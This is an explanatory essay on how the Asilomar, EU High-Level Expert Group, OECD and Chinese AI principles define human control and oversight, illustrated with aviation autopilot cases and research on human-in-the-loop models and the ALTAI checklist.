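# Human oversight in Chinese, EU, OECD and Asilomar AI principles

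## What AI principles are and what human control can mean

AI principles are published lists of norms for people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence. A typical set covers topics such as safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and is not legally binding. Researchers, companies, governments and international organisations issued many such sets between 2017 and 2021. Most of these issuers asked that humans stay in control, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted a person to be able to correct a machine's decision, while others wanted people to decide which tasks to give machines, or wanted someone to answer for the outcome.

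### Who writes AI principles, and why so many appeared

An early survey of the field by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had found 84 documents by April 2019, from private companies, research institutions and public-sector organisations. Later that year, according to Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?*, Jobin put the number above 90.

In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Burri traces the movement back to robotics, for which a British group drafted ethical principles in 2010. Stanford University launched its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in 2014. In 2015, researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter on beneficial AI, and the engineers' association IEEE began a public initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. The Asilomar principles followed in 2017. By then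 the wider public had also noticed AI, and civil-society groups, a trade union federation and companies such as Intel, Google and IBM wrote their own principles.

Burri places this burst of writing in the context of the technical progress of the same years, when learning systems mastered video games and then Go. Governments were also drawing up AI strategies. China's plan of July 2017 included the aim of developing "laws, regulations, and ethical norms" for AI, and in the same year the European Parliament pressed the European Commission to propose legislation. International law had little to offer. States had been meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, but they considered only physical weapons systems, and seven years of talks produced little beyond eleven high-level principles. Much of the appeal of a list of principles is probably that it needs neither a treaty nor a parliamentary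 majority.

Seven texts from these years, by date:

| Date | Text | Issuer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission |
| May 2019, revised May 2024 | OECD AI Principles | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
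| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with universities and companies |
| Mid-2019 (draft) | Joint Pledge on self-discipline in the AI industry | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body |
| June 2019 | Governance Principles for New Generation AI | Expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | The same expert committee |

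None of the seven is law, including those that governments back. The AI principles that G20 leaders agreed on in June 2019, which draw largely on the OECD's work, are also non-binding. Lawyers call such texts soft law. Ienca and Vayena (2020) use that term in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe. The published version of the 2019 survey, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, uses the more cautious "soft-law or non-legal norms".

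Soft norms can still have consequences. The non-governmental organisation AlgorithmWatch excludes legislation from its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* because laws are binding by definition. But the inventory has a category for binding policies, whose issuers can punish non-compliance, for instance by revoking a certificate. By contrast, Burri describes many company principles as a degree of self-commitment that no outsider verifies.

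### Four meanings of human control

The phrase "human control" covers at least four things. The first is delegation, where a person chooses whether to hand a task or decision to a machine. The second is supervision, where a person watches the machine while it runs and can intervene or overrule it; "human oversight" usually has this sense. The third is the power to stop, which can mean switching the system off, taking over from it or, for someone affected by it, leaving it. The fourth is accountability, where a person has to answer for the result whether or not they operated the system. The related term "human agency", the ability of people who use or face an AI system to make their own informed decisions, has most to do with delegation and with leaving.

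An aircraft autopilot shows how these can be separated. American design rules for airliners give pilots the power to stop it. *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, requires each pilot to have a control for quickly disengaging the autopilot, on the control wheel and within easy reach. After a disengagement, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning. A pilot can also push against the flight controls, and the autopilot must not create a hazard in response.

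A separate rule, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes one person directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and gives that person the final say over it, with no exception for when the autopilot is flying. So the second pilot can switch the autopilot off without being the person this rule makes responsible.

People can stop supervising an automated system while they are still at the controls and it is still running. On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188, an Airbus A320 with 144 passengers, was flying from San Diego to Minneapolis on a route the captain had programmed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the two pilots began discussing a new scheduling system and opened their laptops, against airline policy. They had no radio contact with controllers for about an hour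 and 17 minutes, and they missed text messages from the airline's dispatchers and at least nine messages on their displays about the aircraft's position. At the last programmed waypoint, the automatic system reverted to holding its heading and flew the aircraft past Minneapolis at 37,000 feet. The pilots noticed when a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival.

The crew had chosen to delegate the flying and could have taken over at any moment. They were also held accountable afterwards, when the Federal Aviation Administration revoked their licences, as CBS News reported. Only supervision was missing, and the investigators named the crew's failure to monitor as the probable cause.

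Near Denver in December 2025 it was the initial choice that was missing. A twin-engine Beechcraft lost cabin pressure, and Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that selects an airport and lands the aircraft, engaged by itself. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, report the owner's account, in which the two pilots put on oxygen masks, left the system engaged because the situation was complex, and stood ready to resume manual control. They supervised and they could stop it, but they had not handed over the flight. One could object that leaving Autoland on was itself a choice. It was, though only a conscious crew could make it, and Autoland would have engaged for an unconscious one just the same. (It did in fact announce "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, wrongly.)

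The passengers of flight 188 had chosen to board, but once in the air they could not supervise the system, stop it or leave. A right for users to quit an AI system would have to work at the moment they want to quit, and that depends on practical arrangements as much as on law.

### What supervision and answering require

Supervision is the easiest of the four to have only on paper. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human who works as a gate from one who works as a switch. With a gate, the process produces no output until the person contributes something, whereas with a switch, the machine carries on by default and the person can redirect it. If the human does nothing, a computer that needs approval waits, while one that gives the human a limited time to object goes ahead. Baum and Laux count these two computers as different in kind, although they look like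 neighbouring steps on a scale of automation.

Baum and Laux deny that a gate is always a stronger safeguard than a switch, because someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. They use "overseer" only for a person who has been systematically prepared for the role and is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce the risks substantially. They define a human "in the loop" as a gate and a human "on the loop" as a switch. The EU expert group, which described three loop models in 2019, has its own definitions.

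Researchers have tried to specify what that position requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out four requirements from earlier work: causal power over the system, epistemic access (the overseer can know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has an overlapping list, in which reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. Without these, approval becomes largely formal. The crew of flight 188 had the power, the authority and plenty of time. They also had the evidence. The investigators judged the visual cues sufficient, although the laptops may have covered some displays and the alerts made no sound. The crew failed because they were not paying attention, and more controls would not have fixed that. A clerk with ten seconds per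 case could pay full attention and still fail for lack of time.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

People disagree about how far someone should answer for an outcome without being at fault. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. They argue that the person who sets an agent to work should answer for its conduct regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, people answer for an agent more because they delegated work to it and less because they supervise it. The letters to the Northwest pilots were based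 on the more familiar ground of misconduct, which they described with the phrase "on a frolic of your own". The statement that humans "remain responsible" for AI is, on its own, compatible with either view.

### Five questions for any demand for control

A sentence about human control can be vague in several places at once. Five questions locate the gaps.

1. Who holds the control? It may be the operator, a specialist in the subject, a developer, a compliance officer or the person whom a decision affects. Gaube and colleagues expect several of them to share the work, each with an explicit task. "Humans", with nothing further, could mean any of them or mankind as a whole.

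2. Over what do they hold it? The object may be a single output, a system or something larger.

3. At which moment? Baum and Laux separate limits that people set before a system acts, intervention while it runs, and periodic review that changes its later behaviour. In their example of a car's emergency braking, the driver cannot correct the manoeuvre in time but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

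4. By what means? Gaube and colleagues count correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining or redesigning the system as interventions. These differ a lot in strength, since whoever flags a case leaves the outcome to somebody else. Chinese authors also write of controllability (可控), a property that the system itself should have.

5. Who must make it possible? An overseer cannot usually build the stop button or set aside the working hours. Baum and Laux borrow two roles from EU law that help here, the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses it under their own authority.

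The autopilot rule has an answer to each of these questions. The holders are both pilots, the object is the autopilot and autothrust of one aircraft, the moment is any time in flight, and the means are the disengagement controls and physical force. The manufacturer has the duty to provide all this, although the rule itself states only that the controls "must be provided". Readers know that the duty is the manufacturer's because the rule is one of the standards a manufacturer has to meet before an airliner can enter service. A set of principles has no such framework around it, so if it doesn't specify who has to act, the duty may fall on nobody in particular.

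### One decision, one system or the course of development

The question "over what?" needs more care than the others because the same words can refer to things of very different scale. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the two smaller ones with examples from medicine. A radiologist controls a decision when correcting an AI-generated report for one patient, while a system designer controls a system when watching the same tool over many cases, seeing its performance drift and retraining it.

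Neither kind of control can replace the other. Retraining improves later reports but does nothing for a patient the tool has already misdiagnosed. Checking individual decisions can miss harm that builds up across them. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose AI agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Each action matters little, and approving them one by one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Reviewing only the overall pattern is too coarse to protect, for example, the confidentiality she owes to particular colleagues. They propose that she set rules in advance, along with conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, then inspect the logs and revise the rules.

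Control over the course of AI development, by contrast, concerns which systems people build, how capable they make them and how fast. Burri's summary of the Asilomar principles includes race avoidance and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves), neither of which the user of a particular product could supervise. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which Burri also summarises, commits the company to stop competing with another project and assist it if that project comes close to general AI and a race would leave no time for precautions. Laboratories, funders and states would exercise this kind of control through agreements, money and law. A hospital could oversee every AI system on its wards well and still have no say in what developers build next.

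## The Asilomar principles of 2017

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, drew up the 23 Asilomar principles around a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in January 2017. One principle concerns court rulings, several concern how developers should design systems, and others concern what AI research should aim at. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) have 5,720 signatures.

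### The drafting and the 90% rule

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. The organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and condensed the overlapping opinions into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees and rewrote the list. At Asilomar, small breakout groups reviewed it, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all participants which versions they supported, and kept only principles that at least 90% backed.

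The conference programme, which Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, published for the institute, names a little over 150 attendees. Most were AI researchers or people from technology companies, with some economists, philosophers, lawyers and campaigners. If all of them voted, about sixteen were enough to keep a principle out. (Two critical papers, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, and Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, put attendance at around 1,000, which does not fit the institute's own list.)

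Rehbein (2018), in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, objects that requiring 90% approval for each principle excludes minority views. Rehbein's example is principle 18, which warns against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but does not reject the weapons themselves. Rehbein would instead require 90% approval before anyone could use such weapons. Rehbein also infers that the signatories have nothing against these weapons. This goes too far, because under a 90% rule the softer wording could have been adopted even if 85% of participants wanted a ban.

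Blue and Hogan argue that an invitation-only meeting let the people who build and sell the technology set the terms of the debate. Bill Hibbard, who had attended the institute's 2015 conference but was not invited to this one, refused to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he argues that the public should know what every advanced AI system is for and how it works, and that none of the 23 principles requires this. The organisers made modest claims for the principles, describing them in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) as material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

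A procedure like this favours sentences so broad that hardly anyone objects to them, and the principle on human control is one of those.

### Principle 16, clause by clause

Principle 16, titled Human Control, reads: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems ..."

The principle refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. If a bank's managers let a model decide on loans, the bank complies because the managers are human and chose to delegate, even though the applicant had no choice. A government could also satisfy the principle by making the choice for a whole country.

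"Whether" means that people must be able to say no. This is the strictest requirement in the sentence, because people can only choose to delegate work if there is another way to get it done. A firm that has dismissed everyone who could do a job by hand may still formally decide whether to use the machine, but in practice it has no alternative.

The word "how" is harder to interpret. A generous reading includes supervision, because one way to delegate a decision is to have the machine propose and a person approve. But handing the decision over entirely, with no later review, is also a way to delegate it. The principle therefore leaves oversight to the discretion of whoever delegates.

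The final clause looks like a safeguard against machines that set their own goals. In Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021), a polemic against what he sees as rule by experts, the lawyer Richard Stevens calls the clause apparently redundant, like a statement that people will drive cars to destinations that people have chosen. But in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, an essay on principle 16, Conn (2017) imagines a self-driving car that works out that its passenger wants to eat and picks the restaurant. Here a human chose the broad objective of having lunch, while the car chose the particular restaurant. The clause does not settle which level of objective a human must choose.

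The only control in principle 16 is a choice made before the system starts. Neither clause mentions a person who watches the system while it runs, any power to correct or overrule it, or a way to stop it, and none of the other 22 principles mentions stopping either. The crew of flight 188 had made that choice and had also chosen the destination, so they complied with principle 16 while their laptops were open, at least until the aircraft flew past Minneapolis.

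The principles also give no one a duty to ensure human oversight. Principle 9 comes closest. It calls the designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, with a responsibility to shape them, but does not require them to build any particular means of control. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who signed the principles, pointed to a related gap in an interview with the institute (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*). Doctors and architects have licences, required training and codes of ethics, whereas anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer. So no profession could make "humans should choose" an obligation for its members, as certification does for aircraft manufacturers.

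### What researchers said about it

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who attended the conference, doubted whether anyone could break the principle. He suggested to Conn that, because people make AI, a human has in some sense delegated every decision a machine takes. He then answered that the principle is about conscious choice, meaning that people want to have decided which decisions machines should make. For example, the operator of a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has accepted that the robot will choose, within the limits of higher-level commands.

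The reply makes the principle defensible for simple machines. Greene was less sure about flexible ones, and asked how anyone could delegate something to them "without delegating everything". An employer who tells someone to go and solve a problem does not add that they must not commit murder, break the law or spend all the company's money on it, because the employee already knows. With an open-ended AI system, people cannot make a conscious choice about assumptions they have never spelled out. This seems to be the more serious difficulty, and it has grown since 2017 because AI agents now routinely receive instructions like "go and solve it".

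Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and signatory, thought the principle had come too late. He told Conn that people had "already surrendered control", citing stock trading (over 85% of trades, by his figure), power plants and traffic lights. These processes are too fast and complex for a person to control meaningfully. He accepted this as long as the machines make the decisions people would make with enough time, data and intelligence. He wanted people to have a chance to intervene only when the machines' decisions differ from those. He added that identifying such cases is an unsolved problem.

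Speed is a good argument against human supervision of AI, but a weaker one against principle 16, which only requires people to choose beforehand. A trader who cannot follow a thousand orders a second can still decide whether to run the program and how much money to give it. Yampolskiy's point about growing reliance on AI is a stronger objection, because such reliance could undermine people's ability to choose whether to delegate at all.

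John Havens, who ran the IEEE's ethics initiative, wanted people kept in the loop until systems had proved that they work better without them. He considered the period before that point the most dangerous, because people who hear that a system works 99% of the time stop paying attention and then struggle to step in. He concluded that "it still has to be humans delegating first". This is close to principle 16, but the danger he described arises after people have delegated.

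Lin did not think that every decision needs meaningful human control. He thought the amount needed depends on the decision, and that without such control it may be unclear who is responsible. His example was a car that swerves into another to avoid a crash. People don't blame a human driver for a reflex, but if an AI driver makes the same movement, someone programmed or trained it in advance, and the harm begins to look premeditated. The philosopher Susan Schneider worried about systems far more intelligent than people. She did not know how anyone could trust a decision delegated to such a system, since the usual methods of verification seem to fail.

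Most of these people liked the principle. They went on to talk largely about intervention, attention and responsibility, none of which appears in its text.

### Courts, values, power and self-improvement

Four other principles supply parts of what principle 16 lacks, each for a limited class of systems or people.

Under Principle 8, when an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, there should be a satisfactory explanation "auditable by a competent human authority". It is the only one of the 23 principles that provides for a human reviewer. It lets the reviewer inspect the explanation but does not give them power to overturn the decision. Stevens asks who counts as competent, and whether the reviewer would presume the machine correct, as American federal courts do with agency decisions. A court system would have to answer both questions before it could apply the principle. Bartosch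 and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, want an appeal body staffed only by people, and for now they lean towards banning AI from judicial proceedings.

Under principle 10, on value alignment, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Unlike principle 16, it applies for as long as the system runs, but it does not require a person to watch. Anca Dragan, a roboticist who signed the principles, explained the reason for it to the Future of Life Institute, saying that robots will not revolt but will optimise whatever people tell them to, so people need to specify the right thing. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, wanted to extend the principle to systems that work with a human who makes the final decision, since that person also needs to know whose values the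 machine is following.

Hibbard asks how designers should balance the values of people who disagree. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), Schneider doubts that a general AI would share human values, since people cannot even ensure that other people have the right goals. Value alignment is also in some tension with principle 16. A system aligned with human values in general ought to refuse a cruel objective, but the person who chose that objective would then lose the control that principle 16 protects.

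Principle 17, on non-subversion, concerns the people who control highly advanced AI. The power this control gives them should respect and improve "the social and civic processes on which the health of society depends". A dictator who personally decides what to delegate to machines, and for which ends, satisfies principle 16 but would break principle 17. Lin recalled Ray Kurzweil saying on stage at Asilomar that even perfect AI would leave the political problem of guarding against abuse of its power. Hibbard objects that people disagree about what a healthy society is, and so could read the principle in many ways.

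Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It uses "must", where principle 16 uses "should", but does not specify the measures or who is to take them. It also would not cover a system that acquired this ability without being designed to. Researchers had not agreed on how fast self-improvement or copying of this kind would go, or whether it would start, and a panel at the workshop before the conference was titled "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" Bartosch and colleagues find the wording appropriate to the danger but criticise it for never considering a ban. The later *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* also cover long-term planning.

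### Principle 1 in Chinese

A bilingual copy of the *Asilomar AI Principles* on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computer science website words principle 1 differently in English and Chinese. In English, the goal of AI research is to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". In Chinese, the goal is to create 有益(于人类)而不是不受(人类)控制的智能, roughly "intelligence that is beneficial (to humans) and not outside (human) control". The unnamed translator put the references to humans in brackets, presumably to mark them as additions.

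The change shifts the requirement from the researcher to the machine. In *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) explains the English sentence as a call for researchers to think about where their work leads. Stuart Russell makes a comparison there with civil engineers, who could not design a bridge and leave it to someone else to worry whether it stays up. A laboratory with an admirable purpose might still build a system that nobody can control, which would satisfy the English principle as Conn reads it but violate the Chinese one. The translation also moves human control to the top of the list, whereas the English version first names it in principle 16.

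The English word "undirected" is obscure. Susan Craw, a computing professor whom Conn interviewed, found it a little strange, and Stevens complains that the list never defines it. Bartosch and colleagues in Germany and Blue and Hogan in Canada both take it to mean "uncontrolled", so the translator's identical reading need not reflect a Chinese preoccupation with control.

Elsewhere the same translation weakens control. In principle 16, which omits the phrase "delegate decisions", humans choose how and whether to have AI systems accomplish human-chosen goals. Principle 8 requires an explanation that experts in the field accept, instead of one that an authority can audit. Principle 17 concerns power granted to AI, whereas the English concerns the power of those who control it, and the "social and civic processes" become a social and civic order (秩序). Compared with the English, this version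 more strongly requires that AI stay under control but less strongly requires that its controllers be accountable.

### What the institute has asked for since

The institute addressed its later demands to particular actors. In March 2023 it called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a letter that, as Blue and Hogan note, cited the Asilomar principles. That October it joined the campaign group Encode Justice in a letter on AI licensing that asked for three specific US policies. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". Bartosch and colleagues had criticised principle 22 for lacking a similar ban. Under principle 16, people choose whether to hand decisions to an existing system, whereas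 the 2025 statement concerns whether anyone may build the system.

In February 2026 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute urged lawmakers to write red lines for AI into law, so that safety would not depend on a company's internal policy. In September 2026 the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin that November on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

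## The EU expert group's guidelines of 2019

Under the Asilomar principles, whoever delegated a task decided whether anyone would supervise the AI system. Two years later, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI called for human supervision and described three ways to arrange it. The Commission had set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

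The High-Level Expert Group on AI took the ethical principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) from AI4People, an academic project that had condensed six earlier documents, including the Asilomar list, into a handful of principles. The group itself tied these principles to European law and then worked out what they require of an AI system.

### From fundamental rights to oversight

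The guidelines start from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group derives four ethical principles from these rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it made a decision). It then derives seven requirements for AI systems from the principles, and the first is "human agency and oversight".

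The draft illustrates the method with human dignity, the idea that people have value simply because they are human. Since they have this value, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. They can only choose freely if they know what they are choosing, so autonomy in practice requires informed consent. The group admitted that the order is less tidy than this, because values often come before the rights that supposedly produce them.

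The final version uses a different argument to get from autonomy to oversight. People who interact with AI must keep control over their own lives, and AI systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. The division of work between people and machines should leave people a meaningful choice. The group concludes that humans must oversee the work processes of AI systems.

This last step is the weakest, because the overseer is often not the person whose autonomy is at stake. If a bank refuses someone a loan and an employee checks the refusal, the applicant does not gain any self-determination. The applicant may get a more accurate decision, but that benefit belongs under fairness or the prevention of harm. The guidelines allow for such benefits, since oversight is also meant to prevent "other adverse effects" besides threats to autonomy. But if oversight is meant to prevent errors, its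 value depends on how many errors the overseers catch.

### The three parts of the first requirement

Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online reference entry adapted from the guidelines, closely follows the wording of the requirement. Its first part concerns fundamental rights. If a system could harm these rights, an organisation should assess the impact before developing the system, including whether it can reduce the risks or whether they are justified "as necessary in a democratic society" to respect the rights of others. The organisation should also have a way to receive outside feedback about possible infringements.

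Under the second part, human agency, users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. The group was concerned about systems that influence behaviour in ways that are hard to detect, including manipulation and "herding". People already have a legal right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the group called this right key to user autonomy.

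That right comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was already binding law. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene. The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it covers a bank whose software rejects applicants by itself but may not cover one whose employee reviews the rejections. European data protection authorities have warned that a token reviewer does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Even so, the article gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer improves anything.

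The third part, human oversight, contains the three loop models, a requirement that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight within their mandate, and a rule about testing.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The word "loop" may come from control theory, according to *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on sharing control between people and machines. In control theory, the word describes a system that continuously measures and adjusts its own state, as a thermostat does.

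**Human-in-the-loop** means that a person can intervene "in every decision cycle of the system". For example, Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic controllers who receive recommendations from an AI system and can accept one as it stands, adjust it, replace it with their own judgement or ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it. If the risk seems high, they can temporarily switch off some of the system's functions and work manually. The guidelines add that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

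This definition is looser than the one Baum and Laux use, in which nothing happens until the person in the loop contributes. The expert group requires only that a person be able to intervene. A system that acts after ten seconds unless somebody objects would meet this requirement, as long as somebody could object every time.

**Human-on-the-loop** means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in the way. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network. If the network recognises a pedestrian, the car brakes. The driver does not have to approve the decision, and there is no procedure for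 aborting it.

Engineers are the main overseers here, and what they can monitor depends on the version. In the two later versions that Borg and colleagues plan, the car temporarily stores images, radar data and SMIRK's output and sends them to the company, where engineers can examine the system's decisions. The two earlier versions have no network connection, so engineers cannot observe the system's behavior after the car leaves the factory, and only the driver notices when the car brakes unnecessarily. Borg and colleagues classify SMIRK as human-on-the-loop without distinguishing the versions, though the unconnected ones largely lack the monitoring that makes up half of the definition.

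**Human-in-command** means that a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants. Management uses it for warehouse jobs but not for senior posts, and lets recruiters depart from the ranking. After six months, management finds that the software has been marking down older applicants and stops using it. Nobody had to check each ranking. This model is the closest of the three to Asilomar's principle 16 because it includes the decision not to use AI at all, but it also requires the people in command to keep checking the results.

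The guidelines do not rank the three models of oversight. *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, a study of workers' representatives and AI in personnel management, ranks them as low, medium and high levels of oversight, with human-in-command at the top. The study's expert group preferred that level, but one expert explained the preference by saying that a human should be able to overrule the system "in every step", which the guidelines call human-in-the-loop. The managers in the example can abolish the software without ever correcting a ranking, while a recruiter who corrects rankings all day may have no say in whether the company keeps it. An organisation may well need both models.

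### Less oversight, more testing

Since people cannot intervene everywhere, the guidelines allow other safeguards to compensate. All else being equal, the less a human can oversee a system, the more extensively its makers must test it and the stricter its governance must be. No one can review SMIRK's decision to brake, for example, so nearly all the assurance has to come from work done beforehand, such as testing it in simulated traffic, limiting the conditions in which it operates, and building a "safety cage" that rejects camera images unlike those in the training data.

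The rule does not specify how much testing makes up for a missing reviewer, or whether some uses are unacceptable without one, however good the tests are. An organisation could also apply the rule in reverse and argue that it can test less because it has a reviewer. That argument works only if the reviewer catches the errors the tests would have found.

The draft instead required more testing for more autonomous systems. A footnote distinguished five levels of autonomy, from programs that only respond to a stimulus to machines that have to understand the rules and conventions of their surroundings. The two versions can give opposite answers about how much testing a system needs. An emergency brake has one narrow task and would probably rank low on the draft's scale, but the final wording requires a lot of testing because no one can oversee the brake in the moment. An AI agent that plans a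 week of work and submits each step for approval would rank high on the draft's scale, but under the final wording the approvals would reduce the testing required.

The final wording seems better for the brake, which is dangerous because nobody can correct it. It is riskier for the agent, because someone who approves two hundred steps a day can formally oversee all of them but may be reading very few.

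### What else changed after the draft

The draft guidelines listed ten requirements alphabetically, with "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" fourth and "Respect for (& Enhancement of) Human Autonomy" sixth. The oversight requirement dealt with people who supervise or work with a system, while the autonomy requirement dealt with manipulation and the user's own preferences. The final text lists agency and oversight first, as a single requirement that covers both the user and the overseer. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's commentary, describes the new framework as more streamlined.

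The final version added the three loop models. The draft's requirement on oversight mentioned only "more or earlier human intervention" for systems with a greater impact on society. But the draft was firmer that people who use an AI system, particularly at work, should be allowed to deviate from its recommendations. In the final version, the ability to override a decision is one of several things that a human in command may arrange.

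The largest loss from the draft was in the rights of people affected by AI. The draft's principle of autonomy gave consumers and users the right to decide whether to be subject to "direct or indirect" AI decision-making, to know that they were dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. A footnote extended this to the workplace, where employees would decide individually and collectively how AI systems operate. The draft also gave citizens a systematic opportunity to opt out of automated treatment of their data by government bodies.

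The final version of the principle contains none of these rights, and the protections that remain are narrower. The section on transparency offers the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine where fundamental rights require it, and the section on agency relies on the GDPR right, which covers only decisions that are fully automated and significant. Customers who could opt out of every indirect use of AI would be hard to serve, since banks screen card payments for fraud and email services filter spam. But this is a reason to limit the right to opt out to certain decisions, which the final text could have listed, rather than to remove it.

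### The assessment list of 2020

The guidelines ended with a trial list of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems. Organisations tested the list between June and December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. The group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), on 17 July 2020.

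Pratesi and Siebert count 19 questions in ALTAI on agency and oversight. The questions on agency ask, among other things, whether people might rely on the system too much and whether it could interfere with their decisions in unintended ways. Five main questions deal with oversight:

1. Is the system self-learning or autonomous, and which of the three loop models applies to it? (Organisations can tick more than one.)
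2. Have the overseers had specific training in how to exercise oversight?
3. Are there mechanisms to detect and respond to undesirable effects on users or other people?
4. Is there a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation?
5. Has the organisation taken specific measures to control a self-learning or autonomous system?

The trial version had more pointed questions about who the human in control was, and when and with which tools that person could intervene. The 2020 list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, omits these questions, so an organisation can tick "human-on-the-loop" without naming anyone. It describes a shorter list of questions as the first result of feedback from users of the trial list, who had wanted something more feasible.

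Borg and colleagues answered the questions for a real design, SMIRK. They reported that it has no stop procedure for its split-second decisions, and concluded that training the developers in oversight was therefore crucial. False alarms turned out to be harder to detect than missed pedestrians. The company can infer a miss from the driver's own braking or from a collision, but the engineers learn of needless braking only if the driver reports it, for instance with a feedback button. The team considered false alarms the main hazard, since a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. To prevent drivers from relying on SMIRK too much, they suggested a dashboard light that shows when the system is ready to intervene, and left the choice to the car manufacturer.

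In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) had one representative from each of three health care pilot projects for older people complete the online version. At the end of each section, the respondents rated their own compliance from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"), and the tool generated recommendations. It advised two projects, one on physical rehabilitation at home and one on exchanging health data across borders, to avoid over-reliance on the system and to train the people who monitor it. The partners found the tool reliable and easy to use. It is good at reminding a team of something it has forgotten, but a team that has trained its overseers can answer "yes" without knowing whether the training worked.

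### Whether overseers catch errors

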